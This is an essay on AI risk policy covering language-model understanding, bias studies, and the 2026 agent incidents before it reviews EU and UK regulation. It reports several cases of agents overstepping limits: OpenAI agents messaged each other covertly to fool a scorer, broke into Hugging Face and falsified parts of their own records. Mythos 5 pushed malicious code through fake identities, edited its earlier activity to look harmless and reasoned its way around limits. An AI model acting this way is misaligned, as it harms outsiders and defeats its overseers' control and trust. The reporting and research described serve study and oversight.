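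Bender's slides also address a common retort: "But how do I know that you're not just a stochastic parrot?" She has objected for years that people who talk this way belittle human beings. This moral objection does not settle what models can do, and neither does the retort, since doubts about whether other people have minds are not evidence that a machine has one.

Some cognitive scientists defend a related position, that language is something people do together, with their bodies, in a shared situation. They argue that a model's output is as different from human language as an airliner is from a hummingbird. The comparison is a good reason to be wary of using chatbots to study how people talk. It is weaker as an argument that models lack ability, because an airliner can fly despite being so different from a hummingbird.

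Others think that a system shows understanding by using words correctly and reasoning with them. *The Meaning of Context and Co-text* quotes two researchers who were already willing to credit models with understanding in 2022. Christopher Manning held that they "understand meaning", and Blaise Agüera y Arcas that what they do "amounts to understanding". The old objection was that good scores might come from hints in the test, as BERT's had. That objection does not apply to the 3SUM algorithm, because there was no answer to leak.

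Anyone who judges understanding by use must also count the failures. The models in Epoch's experiment could explain why repeated runs inflate a score, but then produced research that their graders could not take at face value. By this standard, a model can understand statistics rather well and still understand little about what makes a finding worth reporting. Understanding then comes in degrees and varies by subject, so a policy document cannot describe it with a plain "yes" or "no".

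*The Meaning of Context and Co-text* takes a position between these two. It distinguishes the context in which people speak, such as a shared room or a common purpose, from the *co-text*, the other words around an expression. Models lack much of the context, but on this account they can make up for it remarkably well, because people wrote the texts while living in such contexts and the patterns in their words are closely tied to those contexts. This explains why models do so well and why one should expect them to have trouble with matters that people seldom write down.

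Another possibility is that "understanding" names several abilities that usually go together in people. Someone who understands the sentence "the bridge is unsafe" can infer that lorries should keep off it, recognise the bridge, work out why the speaker mentioned it, and may feel alarmed. There is now very strong evidence that models can make such inferences, and training on images helps them recognise objects. Researchers disagree about whether models can work out a speaker's reasons, and they have no accepted test for whether models feel anything. Two researchers can therefore agree about the result of every experiment and still give opposite answers when a survey asks whether models understand.

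This is also why the British forecast about weapons that understand "higher-level intent" has no grade. In the session that produced the 3SUM algorithm, an employee asked a model to strengthen some cryptographic constructions, and it found a way to undermine the assumption behind them. Observers could disagree about whether the model grasped what the employee wanted to know or failed to follow instructions.

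## Which risks materialised: bias, loss of control, or both?

Both kinds of harm have occurred. Researchers still find automated tools that treat some groups worse than others, and language models still generate false statements that sound confident. In 2026 AI agents also broke into computer systems and tried to deceive people, although nobody had told them to.

### Bias since ChatGPT

Bias in hiring is easy to test because researchers can change the name on a résumé and leave the rest alone. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington did this in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024). They used more than 500 résumés, 120 names and three language models that score how well a document matches a job description. The models significantly favoured names associated with white people in 85% of the tests, and names associated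 with women in 11%.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found a bias in the other direction when chat models from several companies screened job candidates. In simple tests, telling the models not to discriminate removed the differences between groups. The differences returned when the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, always in favour of Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

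The two studies used different models and tasks, so both can be right. Together they suggest that models don't always simply reproduce the prejudices in their training text. The further training that chat models receive after learning to predict text may have made some of them overcorrect for those prejudices. An employer therefore can't assume that a tool is neutral, or guess whom it will disadvantage.

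In lending, Donald Bowen and colleagues gave a language model real American mortgage applications in which they had altered the race and credit score (*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, 2024). Black applicants needed credit scores about 120 points higher than white applicants to get the same approval rate. Telling the model to use no bias almost closed that gap, but Karvonen and Marks's results are a reason to doubt that such a simple fix would work in a bank.

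Older kinds of software have similar problems. In 2025, Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw described how Amsterdam tried to build a fair program for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The first version wrongly flagged migrants more often than others. The developers corrected for this, but in a live trial the program wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and the city abandoned it. Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the face-matching software used with the Police National Database, and the Home Office published the results in December 2025. At one setting, the software returned false matches in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people.

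The courts have been slower. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after employers that used its screening tools rejected him more than 100 times. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let his age discrimination claim go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over, without deciding whether the tools discriminate.

Most of this evidence shows what tools do in tests. It is much weaker evidence of how many people have lost a job or a loan as a result. The chat models in the hiring and lending experiments are also older than those of 2026.

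### Confident falsehoods

Emily Bender and her colleagues warned in 2021 that fluent text misleads readers, and their warning has held up well. In a 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters checked about 3,000 of four AI assistants' answers to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and major accuracy errors in 20%. In an English High Court case that year, a claimant's lawyers cited 45 authorities, 18 of which did not exist.

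*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, partly explains why models state falsehoods. Most tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model with a 10% chance of guessing correctly scores higher on average if it guesses. OpenAI compared two of its models on short factual questions. They got almost the same share right, but one declined to answer 1% of the questions and got 75% wrong, while the other declined 52% and got 26% wrong. Both models predict text, but how often they state falsehoods depends heavily on what developers reward.

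### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity exercises. Each agent had to break into an assigned program through one specified weakness, and its instructions ruled out other routes. The exercises' creators estimated that between 30% and 40% of them were impossible.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, used about 1,300 records of the agents' reasoning and actions to reconstruct what followed. Two of them worked for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both safety organisations. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, largely about how to fool the automatic scorer into passing them on impossible exercises. About 700 then helped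 break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

The agents had already worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they held back because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. They attacked another company to get around this check, which OpenAI had never built.

Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." This rarely stopped them, although one agent refused to take part and another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. Some took on experiments likely to ruin their own chance of success because the results would help the other agents. As far as the investigators could tell, about 7% falsified small parts of the record of their own actions.

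The agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers and moved through its internal systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* did not cover the extent of the damage or a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, because the terms agreed with OpenAI excluded both. A commenter on the LessWrong copy called the terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted the kind of access that US transport accident investigators have. Wijk and colleagues praised OpenAI's openness, but acknowledged that they had made some drafting choices partly to avoid deterring other companies. They also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records, and could not rule out that it had misled them. About 5% of the attacking agents ran on the same model. One of the three investigators called the incident "a major warning shot" when writing personally in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

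### A government test and a government portal

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident that month. It ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, with internet access on and the developers' safety filters off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs, or about one in five.

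In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

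In August, AISI also saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. In September, Australians learned that in June an OpenAI agent had got into a data portal of Medicare, their public health insurance scheme. Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) reports that the agent was doing a health research task at the time, not a hacking exercise. The agent reached both public and non-public files. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports that OpenAI took nearly three months to disclose the breach.

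The harm in this case is still uncertain. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that nobody believed "at this stage" that the agent had accessed personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). Hollingworth reports that the agent may have compromised three other government systems (*Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, 2026). *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes emails and texts that suggest delays and worry in Canberra.

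### What the model answered when asked

During its attack, Mythos 5 wrote that the maintainer was a character in the exercise. If it had good grounds for this, the episode would be an honest mistake. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested that explanation for AISI.

They took the model's summary of its work from just before it submitted the malicious code, and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. In some runs of each version, they let the model continue while another program simulated the internet so that nobody could be harmed. In others, they asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

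With about four added statements, the model answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With all 16, it still attacked in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also often attacked in circumstances where they answered that doing so would hurt someone. The result depends partly on the question, since the gap between answers and conduct was clear in just three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

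Mythos 5's reasons for treating the maintainer as fictional were poor. In 90% of its answers it cited a project file meant for an AI coding assistant, though plenty of human programmers use such assistants. It sometimes argued that the date, 2026, was a sign of a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 such invalid arguments, all of which supported the conclusion that let the attack continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that help finish a task, though they had no access to the training. This is also the kind of confident falsehood that Bender and her colleagues warned about, except that here the model acted on it.

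The team then wrote 100 other simulated scenarios to see how common the behaviour was.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
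| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs the model wrote that the results it was seeing were fabricated. The low figures for Anthropic's newer models are also uncertain, because those models more often wrote that someone might be testing their conduct. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or this awareness explains the improvement.

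### Does dangerous autonomy require understanding?

The 2026 incidents refute Axel Voss's assumption that only general AI or superintelligence could escape human control. None of the models involved was general AI, yet all took consequential actions their operators did not intend.

In the AISI experiment, the maintainer was in the same danger whether or not the model understood what it was doing. If its answers show that it understood that a real person would suffer, that understanding did not prevent the attack. If the answers were only patterns in text, as Bender would probably say, then a system without understanding carried out a sustained attempt to deceive a stranger.

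A defender of the deflationary view could say that the model had some grasp of the harm when answering questions but failed to apply it during a long task. Järviniemi and colleagues similarly suggest that the model's training in good conduct may carry over less well to long, difficult work than to direct questions. On this reading, more reliable understanding might have made the model safer. That is plausible, but it supports tighter control over agents.

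The attacks did require ability. GPT-5.5 never delivered malicious code in the 100 scenarios, but its stated reasons for not doing so were mostly practical, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might have gone further. The risk is the same whether or not the definition of understanding includes skills such as judging what might persuade a maintainer.

The agents' internet access and persistence also mattered. Many kept trying after they had run out of permitted ways to succeed. Impossible or misconfigured tasks made this worse but do not fully explain it, because in some of AISI's runs the agent misbehaved even though it had the instructions it needed.

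These three conditions are still not sufficient. Opus 5 attempted delivery in 1% of runs and Mythos 5 in 60%, although both had the same scenarios and access. In a separate analysis of cheating in its cybersecurity tests, AISI found that every model sometimes tried to cheat and that the rate did not rise or fall with capability. AISI concluded that the details of training matter a great deal. A regulator who wants to know whether an agent is dangerous therefore has to look at how it behaves under pressure as well as how capable it is.

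### An engineering failure?

A deflationist could reply that people made the mistakes. Companies and a government institute connected software built for hacking exercises to the open internet, turned off the filters and failed to watch it. On this view, talk of machines out of control lets these organisations avoid the blame.

The facts support much of this. The programmer Simon Willison wrote that the attacks were "entirely unsurprising" given the way AISI had set up its tests. AISI admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved, and that it had no monitoring designed to follow the tests as they ran. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four similar incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into real systems. The models had been told that they had no internet connection, but a misconfiguration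 had given them one. In one incident, according to Forkast, 15 real systems downloaded a malicious package that Mythos 5 had published. Forkast adds that Anthropic considered this closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (the model's reliability in acting as its developers intend).

The reply is right that responsibility lies with the organisations that ran these tests, since nobody can fine a model and they could have prevented the attacks with better network controls. But it does not show that autonomy risk is unreal, because weak containment is one way that risk arises. Network access alone does not explain the software's behaviour, since a spreadsheet with the same access would not invent people to vouch for its work. If the attacks were unsurprising, informed people already expected such software to act beyond its instructions.

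Engineering failure also can't explain why models behaved so differently under the same conditions. The Medicare breach fits the reply less well than the others, since the agent's task was health research.

The same argument would apply to bias, since Amazon chose the data for its hiring tool and the Dutch tax authority chose to trust its fraud algorithm. These were also failures of engineering and responsibility, and critics of those systems rightly took that as a reason for rules.

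### Comparing the harms

| | Bias | Unintended action by agents |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | Potentially everyone whom a tool assesses, which can mean millions | So far a small number of organisations, and individuals whom agents targeted |
| Severity so far | Debt, wrongful arrest, lost chances of work or credit | Intrusions into private systems; little confirmed injury to individuals |
| Possible severity | Lasting inequality between groups | Depends on what agents can reach, and could be very large |
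| Evidence | Many experiments and audits, but little data on actual decisions | Detailed records of a few incidents, mostly in developers' hands |

Bias has hurt more people so far. The Dutch benefits affair alone, which predates ChatGPT, did more confirmed harm to families than all the agent incidents described here combined. Someone who prioritises known victims, or the state's duty to stop unlawful discrimination, still has a good argument for putting bias first.

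The agent incidents are better evidence of what could happen than of actual harm. A cautious maintainer stopped the worst attempt in the AISI tests, but a busier one might have missed it. The incidents are also rare relative to how much the models do. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had a model review the 9.2 million that were flagged, and found no further case as serious as its four. An earlier, smaller search had missed one of those four, so this one may also have missed cases.

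The records of bias and loss of control are both incomplete. Rejected applicants seldom learn that software made the decision, let alone how it treated other people. A government may not know that an agent has entered its systems until the developer reports it, as happened in Australia in September.

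## How did governments change course after 2022, and who still defends the deflationary view?

Governments wrote about losing control of AI almost three years before the break-ins of 2026. In November 2023, Britain hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

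The signatories began with older concerns, calling fairness, accountability, privacy and bias mitigation, among others, "critically important". They then turned to the most capable general-purpose models, which they said could cause catastrophic harm through deliberate misuse or "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They wrote that these risks arise partly because people do not fully understand the models' capabilities and so find them hard to predict.

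When earlier officials brought up understanding, they usually meant that machines lacked it, whereas the governments at Bletchley worried about how little people understood the machines. They made no forecast about AGI and took no position on whether a model grasps meaning, so their argument doesn't depend on either question. They made no binding commitments. They announced a joint programme of research and testing for only the most advanced models, and for bias they mostly welcomed work already under way elsewhere.

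### The Lords push back

Three months later, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee complained in *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) that the British government had "pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety". The peers, who had heard 41 expert witnesses, described language models as systems that learn relationships between pieces of data and predict sequences, and that are built around "probability and plausibility" rather than factual accuracy. They sensibly used this description to explain why models invent answers.

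They based their ranking of risks on forecasts. They considered a catastrophe, defined as roughly 1,000 deaths or £10 billion of damage, unlikely within three years but did not rule it out. An existential disaster was "almost certain" not to happen within three years and "highly likely" not to happen within ten. They concluded that worries about such a disaster were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate priorities.

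The peers were less confident elsewhere. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, told them that there were no agreed warning signs for catastrophic risk, which they called an "intelligence blind spot". Stuart Russell told them that language models could not yet make and carry out long-term plans, but he could not say with any certainty that fixing this would take more than 20 years. The peers' near-certainty about the danger over the next three years was awkward given that blind spot, but three years is a short time, and the models of early 2024 did go wrong in long tasks.

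One of the peers' scenarios involved agents that move around the internet semi-autonomously and carry out sophisticated attacks. They cited research suggesting that such abilities did not yet exist, but added that sudden leaps were possible. About two and a half years later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The damage was far below the committee's threshold for a catastrophe, but agents had gained the ability within the committee's three-year window.

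The committee called for compulsory safety tests on the powerful models with the greatest potential for harm, because relying on companies' promises "would be naïve". It also called for better protection against discrimination.

### A chapter for models without a purpose

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. During the negotiations, legislators had closed a gap that could leave a general language model outside the Commission's original proposal, and had changed the description of AI.

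| | Commission's proposal, 2021 | Act as adopted, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Techniques | A list: machine learning, logic-based and statistical approaches | No list; the system "infers" how to generate its outputs |
| Objectives | "Human-defined" | "Explicit or implicit" |
| Autonomy | Not part of the definition | "Varying levels of autonomy" |
| General models with no declared purpose | No specific duties | A separate chapter |

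The legislators dropped "human-defined", the wording closest to the deflationary view, and adopted a definition that includes implicit objectives. An implicit objective can be one that a system picked up in training and that nobody wrote down, so the new wording fits the cleaning robot that blinds itself to mess better than the old wording did. The legislators were following a revised definition from the OECD, and there is no sign that they meant to imply that machines have desires.

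The new chapter covers any model that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks, whereas in 2018 the Commission's own expert group had called all AI domain-specific. Developers of the covered models must document them and give information to companies that build on them. A software firm that turns a language model into a hiring product therefore no longer has to rely on the developer to share this information voluntarily.

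Developers have heavier duties for a smaller group of models that the law classes as posing *systemic risk*. Under the test, reprinted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a model belongs in this group if it has "high impact capabilities", judged by suitable technical methods, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

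Engineers estimate that number with a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

Training GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens took about 3.2 × 10²³ operations, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, three times the threshold.

Officials can apply this test without any theory of machine understanding, which is an advantage over the British definition of an autonomous weapon. Developers also know the figure before anyone has tried the finished model. But the test measures the computation used to train a model rather than its abilities, so as training methods improve, a model trained with less computation can match an older one that exceeded the threshold. This is a good reason for the Commission to have the power to add models individually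 and to change the threshold.

Developers of models above the threshold must test them, including by attacking them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. In a 2024 recital, the legislators listed harmful bias and discrimination alongside autonomy risks, such as models that copy themselves or train other models. They also repeated the Bletchley phrase about unintended issues of control.

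### Loss of control in the Code of Practice

These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on sale got two more years to comply. Three weeks earlier, the Commission had published a voluntary Code of Practice to show companies how to comply. *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that nearly 1,000 stakeholders took part in the drafting.

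Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The chairs explain in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's website that the chapter applies to the most advanced models, such as OpenAI's o3. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure such models.

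Companies that sign the chapter must always examine four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The causes can include a model deceiving people, copying itself or resisting changes to its goals. For each risk, the company decides in advance how much it will accept, tests the model, adds safeguards and continues only if the remaining risk is acceptable. In a press release quoted by ASIS International, the Commission gave "risks related to loss of control over the model" as one reason for the rules.

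In 2019 the High-Level Expert Group cut its explanation of a self-improving AGI to a mention in a footnote. In 2025 the Commission was asking companies to test products they already sold for some of the same dangers.

Bias, by contrast, became less prominent in the code. The first draft, from November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, but it is not among the four in the final version. Companies still have to look for further risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they have more room to conclude that discrimination by their model is not systemic. This lends some support to Oleart and Flores Moleón's finding that the code covers little of the social questions of 2019.

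The omission has a reasonable defence. Whether a model discriminates against job applicants depends heavily on how an employer uses it, and the Act has separate rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment. But that defence depended on those rules taking effect on time.

### Europe postpones most of its protection against bias

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Duties for AI in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, will start on 2 August 2028. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline for the listed uses.

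The EU now has almost the reverse of what the Commission proposed in 2021. Developers of very capable models have binding duties, while the core duties on makers of software that ranks job applicants, including the duty to check training data for bias, are still a year away.

The EU's legislators gave practical reasons for the delay. The technical standards for meeting the requirements were late, as was other official guidance, and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would supervise companies. The legislators argued that keeping the original date under these conditions would have raised companies' costs too much to be justified. They did not argue that bias had become less serious or that general-purpose models had become more dangerous, and they made no claim about what machines understand.

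For some products, the delay also lasts past the official deadline. A company that starts selling a hiring filter to private employers in November 2027, for example, can keep selling it after that deadline without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design.

In November 2025, before the Commission had published its proposal, more than 100 organisations, including civil society groups and trade unions, warned of a historic rollback of digital rights. When the legislators consulted them, the EU's data protection authorities supported simpler rules but were concerned about postponing core protections while the technology was changing so fast. Another objection is that the Commission could have tried a temporary substitute for unfinished standards on recruitment software. It had done this with the Code of Practice, which let duties for general-purpose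 models start before their standards were finished. The methods for measuring bias in recruitment software are also older and better tested than those for measuring loss of control.

The legislators' case is strongest for small companies, which can't easily prove that a product is accurate enough when nobody has defined how accurate it must be. And ordinary discrimination and data protection law still protects job applicants. But those laws mostly help people who already suspect that software has treated them unfairly.

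The amendment weakened some protections against present harms, but it also made bias testing easier. A company needs to know people's ethnicity to find out whether a tool disadvantages an ethnic group, but EU law normally restricts recording that information. The legislators extended an exception for bias testing to more companies and more kinds of system, under strict conditions. Companies gained this wider permission well before most of them have a duty to look for bias.

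The legislators also banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban covers general image generators if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. For this one harm, a company can no longer avoid the rules by declaring a harmless purpose for its system.

The postponement affects more than bias. The legislators described the high-risk requirements as a response to "bias, unpredictable model behaviour" and poor robustness, among other problems. Requirements for stop buttons and human oversight in high-risk systems are also delayed. The EU brought forward the regulation of one class of model and put off the regulation of uses, regardless of the type of risk.

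### From experts' warnings to a prime minister's

The *International AI Safety Report*, led by the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, is the closest thing to a shared official description of AI. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members to its advisory panel. According to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, the 2026 edition describes rapid but uneven progress, with systems that solve advanced problems but still make mistakes on simpler ones. Pre-release tests do not always predict how a model will behave in use.

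The experts kept part of the deflationary case, stressing that models fabricate information and write faulty code. They found that no combination of current methods removes such failures entirely, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. They concluded that agents could make this unreliability more dangerous, because people have less chance to step in before something goes wrong. Axel Voss had treated similar limits as a reason for calm, but here they supported more caution.

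On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham went further before a committee of MPs. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by the Prime Minister's Office, he called for nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He wanted people to be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene, developers to disclose risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts to check the developers' work. He also wanted AI to serve good purposes and stay out of the wrong hands. Britain would seek agreement on this during its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

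Burnham relied on a letter from the AI Security Institute. In the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), he quotes the institute's belief that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute also saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work for more powerful systems.

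The worry is that AI might start to build better AI without people. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the same day, describes companies whose agents already write code, repair research software and run experiments, while people still choose the priorities and judge the results. If better AI does more of the research and that research produces even better AI, progress could outrun the testing of safeguards. The institute also wrote that there were reasons progress might slow, and it called its belief about control highly uncertain. Burnham's phrase "a dangerous tipping point" expresses more certainty than the institute did.

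Some of his other evidence concerns the deliberate misuse of AI rather than loss of control over it. Burnham told the MPs that Britain's cybersecurity centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The increase is alarming, but the number of reports also depends on how hard organisations look for signs of AI.

Burnham's 2026 announcement focused on control and did not mention bias or discrimination. When the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it had already said that the institute would not focus on bias. In 2021, a British government had given the long-term risk of AGI a short passage in a strategy about investment and skills.

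### AI as a normal technology

Researchers still defend parts of the deflationary view, but rarely all of it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, published the essay *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025. Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna published their book *The AI Con* a month later. AlgorithmWatch set out its position that September, and in November dozens of researchers wrote an open letter to Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission.

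| Position | Claims | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Forecast: AI will change society slowly and people can stay in control; priority: discrimination, inequality and concentrated power before runaway AI | Resilience, incident reporting, research; no restrictions on who may have capable models |
| Bender and Hanna | Mechanism; understanding; forecast: products will fall short of their sellers' promises; priority: present harms | Transparency, liability, rights for workers and over data |
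| AlgorithmWatch | Priority: highly capable models in use now before AGI | Urgent action on those models |
| Letter to von der Leyen | Forecast: no scientific basis for expecting human-like reasoning in 2026 | Retraction, impartial scientific advice |

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will spread slowly, and their argument doesn't depend on the claim that AI is only statistics. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they accept that AI may transform the economy. But after a better model is invented, companies have to build products with it, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to change around them. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to redesign the buildings. They expect adoption to be slower still in hospitals and power stations, where mistakes can kill people.

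Slow adoption would give people time to develop controls such as audits, monitoring and strict limits on what a system may access. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a system's ability from its power, arguing that a very capable system can do great damage only if somebody gives it access to money, machines or networks, or fails to keep it out. They therefore regard catastrophe from a misaligned AI as the most speculative of the risks they discuss, and put more weight on entrenched discrimination, job losses, surveillance and the concentration of power.

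Another reason they oppose licensing powerful models or limiting their spread is that this would leave AI in the hands of a few companies, which would concentrate power further and create single points of failure. They prefer policies that help whichever forecast proves right, including better cyber defences, protection for whistleblowers and compulsory incident reporting.

This is the best of the current deflationary positions, because almost no discovery about what models understand would refute it. It is weakest when applied to the AI industry, where a developer can use a new model for its own research the day training finishes, without redesigning a factory. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not in wide use anywhere. Ordinary controls would probably have stopped them, but Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast assumes that organisations will apply such controls in time, and neither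 OpenAI nor the British government's testing institute applied them in time.

Burnham's proposals on incident reporting and outside checks would be consistent with their essay, so in practice the two sides disagree only over licences for powerful models.

### The case against the hype

Bender and Hanna still defend nearly all of the deflationary view. They argue that "artificial intelligence" is a marketing term that covers very different products and makes them all sound like minds. Bender calls a chatbot a "synthetic text extruding machine". In their view, nobody means what it produces, so an employer who replaces a teacher or a therapist with one is substituting an imitation for the real service, usually for people too poor to refuse it. They also argue that those who promise superintelligence and those who fear it are spreading the same false story, which draws attention away from stolen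 work, underpaid data labellers and discrimination.

Those who still defend the deflationary view want companies to disclose their training data and to answer for what their products generate. They also want stronger rights for workers, and they admire the Hollywood writers whose 2023 strike won limits on how studios use AI. Much of this is sound however capable the software is, since a writer who loses work to software trained on her scripts has the same complaint even if it writes well.

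The policy runs into trouble where it relies on the product being bad. A union that expects the software to fail can wait for employers to regret buying it, while one that expects it to succeed will bargain over retraining, pay and who owns the gains. For many kinds of programming and mathematics, it is now safer to expect success. Bender and Hanna are also wrong that people fear losing control only if they believe machines have minds. Government testers concluded that Mythos 5 was dangerous from its actions alone.

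AlgorithmWatch makes a more limited argument, objecting only to the share of attention that AGI receives. It wants governments to act on the highly capable models already in use, so its priorities are compatible with the Code of Practice, including the Code's tests for loss of control. Lawmakers can follow its advice without deciding where today's capable models end and AGI begins, which a critic could argue is hard to do when companies use today's models to build AGI.

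### Who gets to forecast for the Commission?

The letter to von der Leyen concerned a claim she made at a budget conference in May 2025. She said the Commission had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 and now expected this in 2026. When the Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked what the forecast was based on, the Commission cited statements by the heads of companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia. The researchers called such statements marketing and asked von der Leyen to retract the claim.

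They were right that the evidence was weak. These executives profit when governments believe them, and a body that plans a budget for 27 countries should be able to cite something better. Despite its poor sources, the forecast has held up better than the letter. The 3SUM algorithm shows reasoning at or above human level within its field, though models still do open-ended research badly, and "approach human reasoning" is vague enough to cover both.

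Doubts about machine reasoning need not lead to weak rules, as the council that published the letter shows. In 2022 its researcher Kris Shrishak was among those who criticised the EU for leaving general-purpose AI out of the law.
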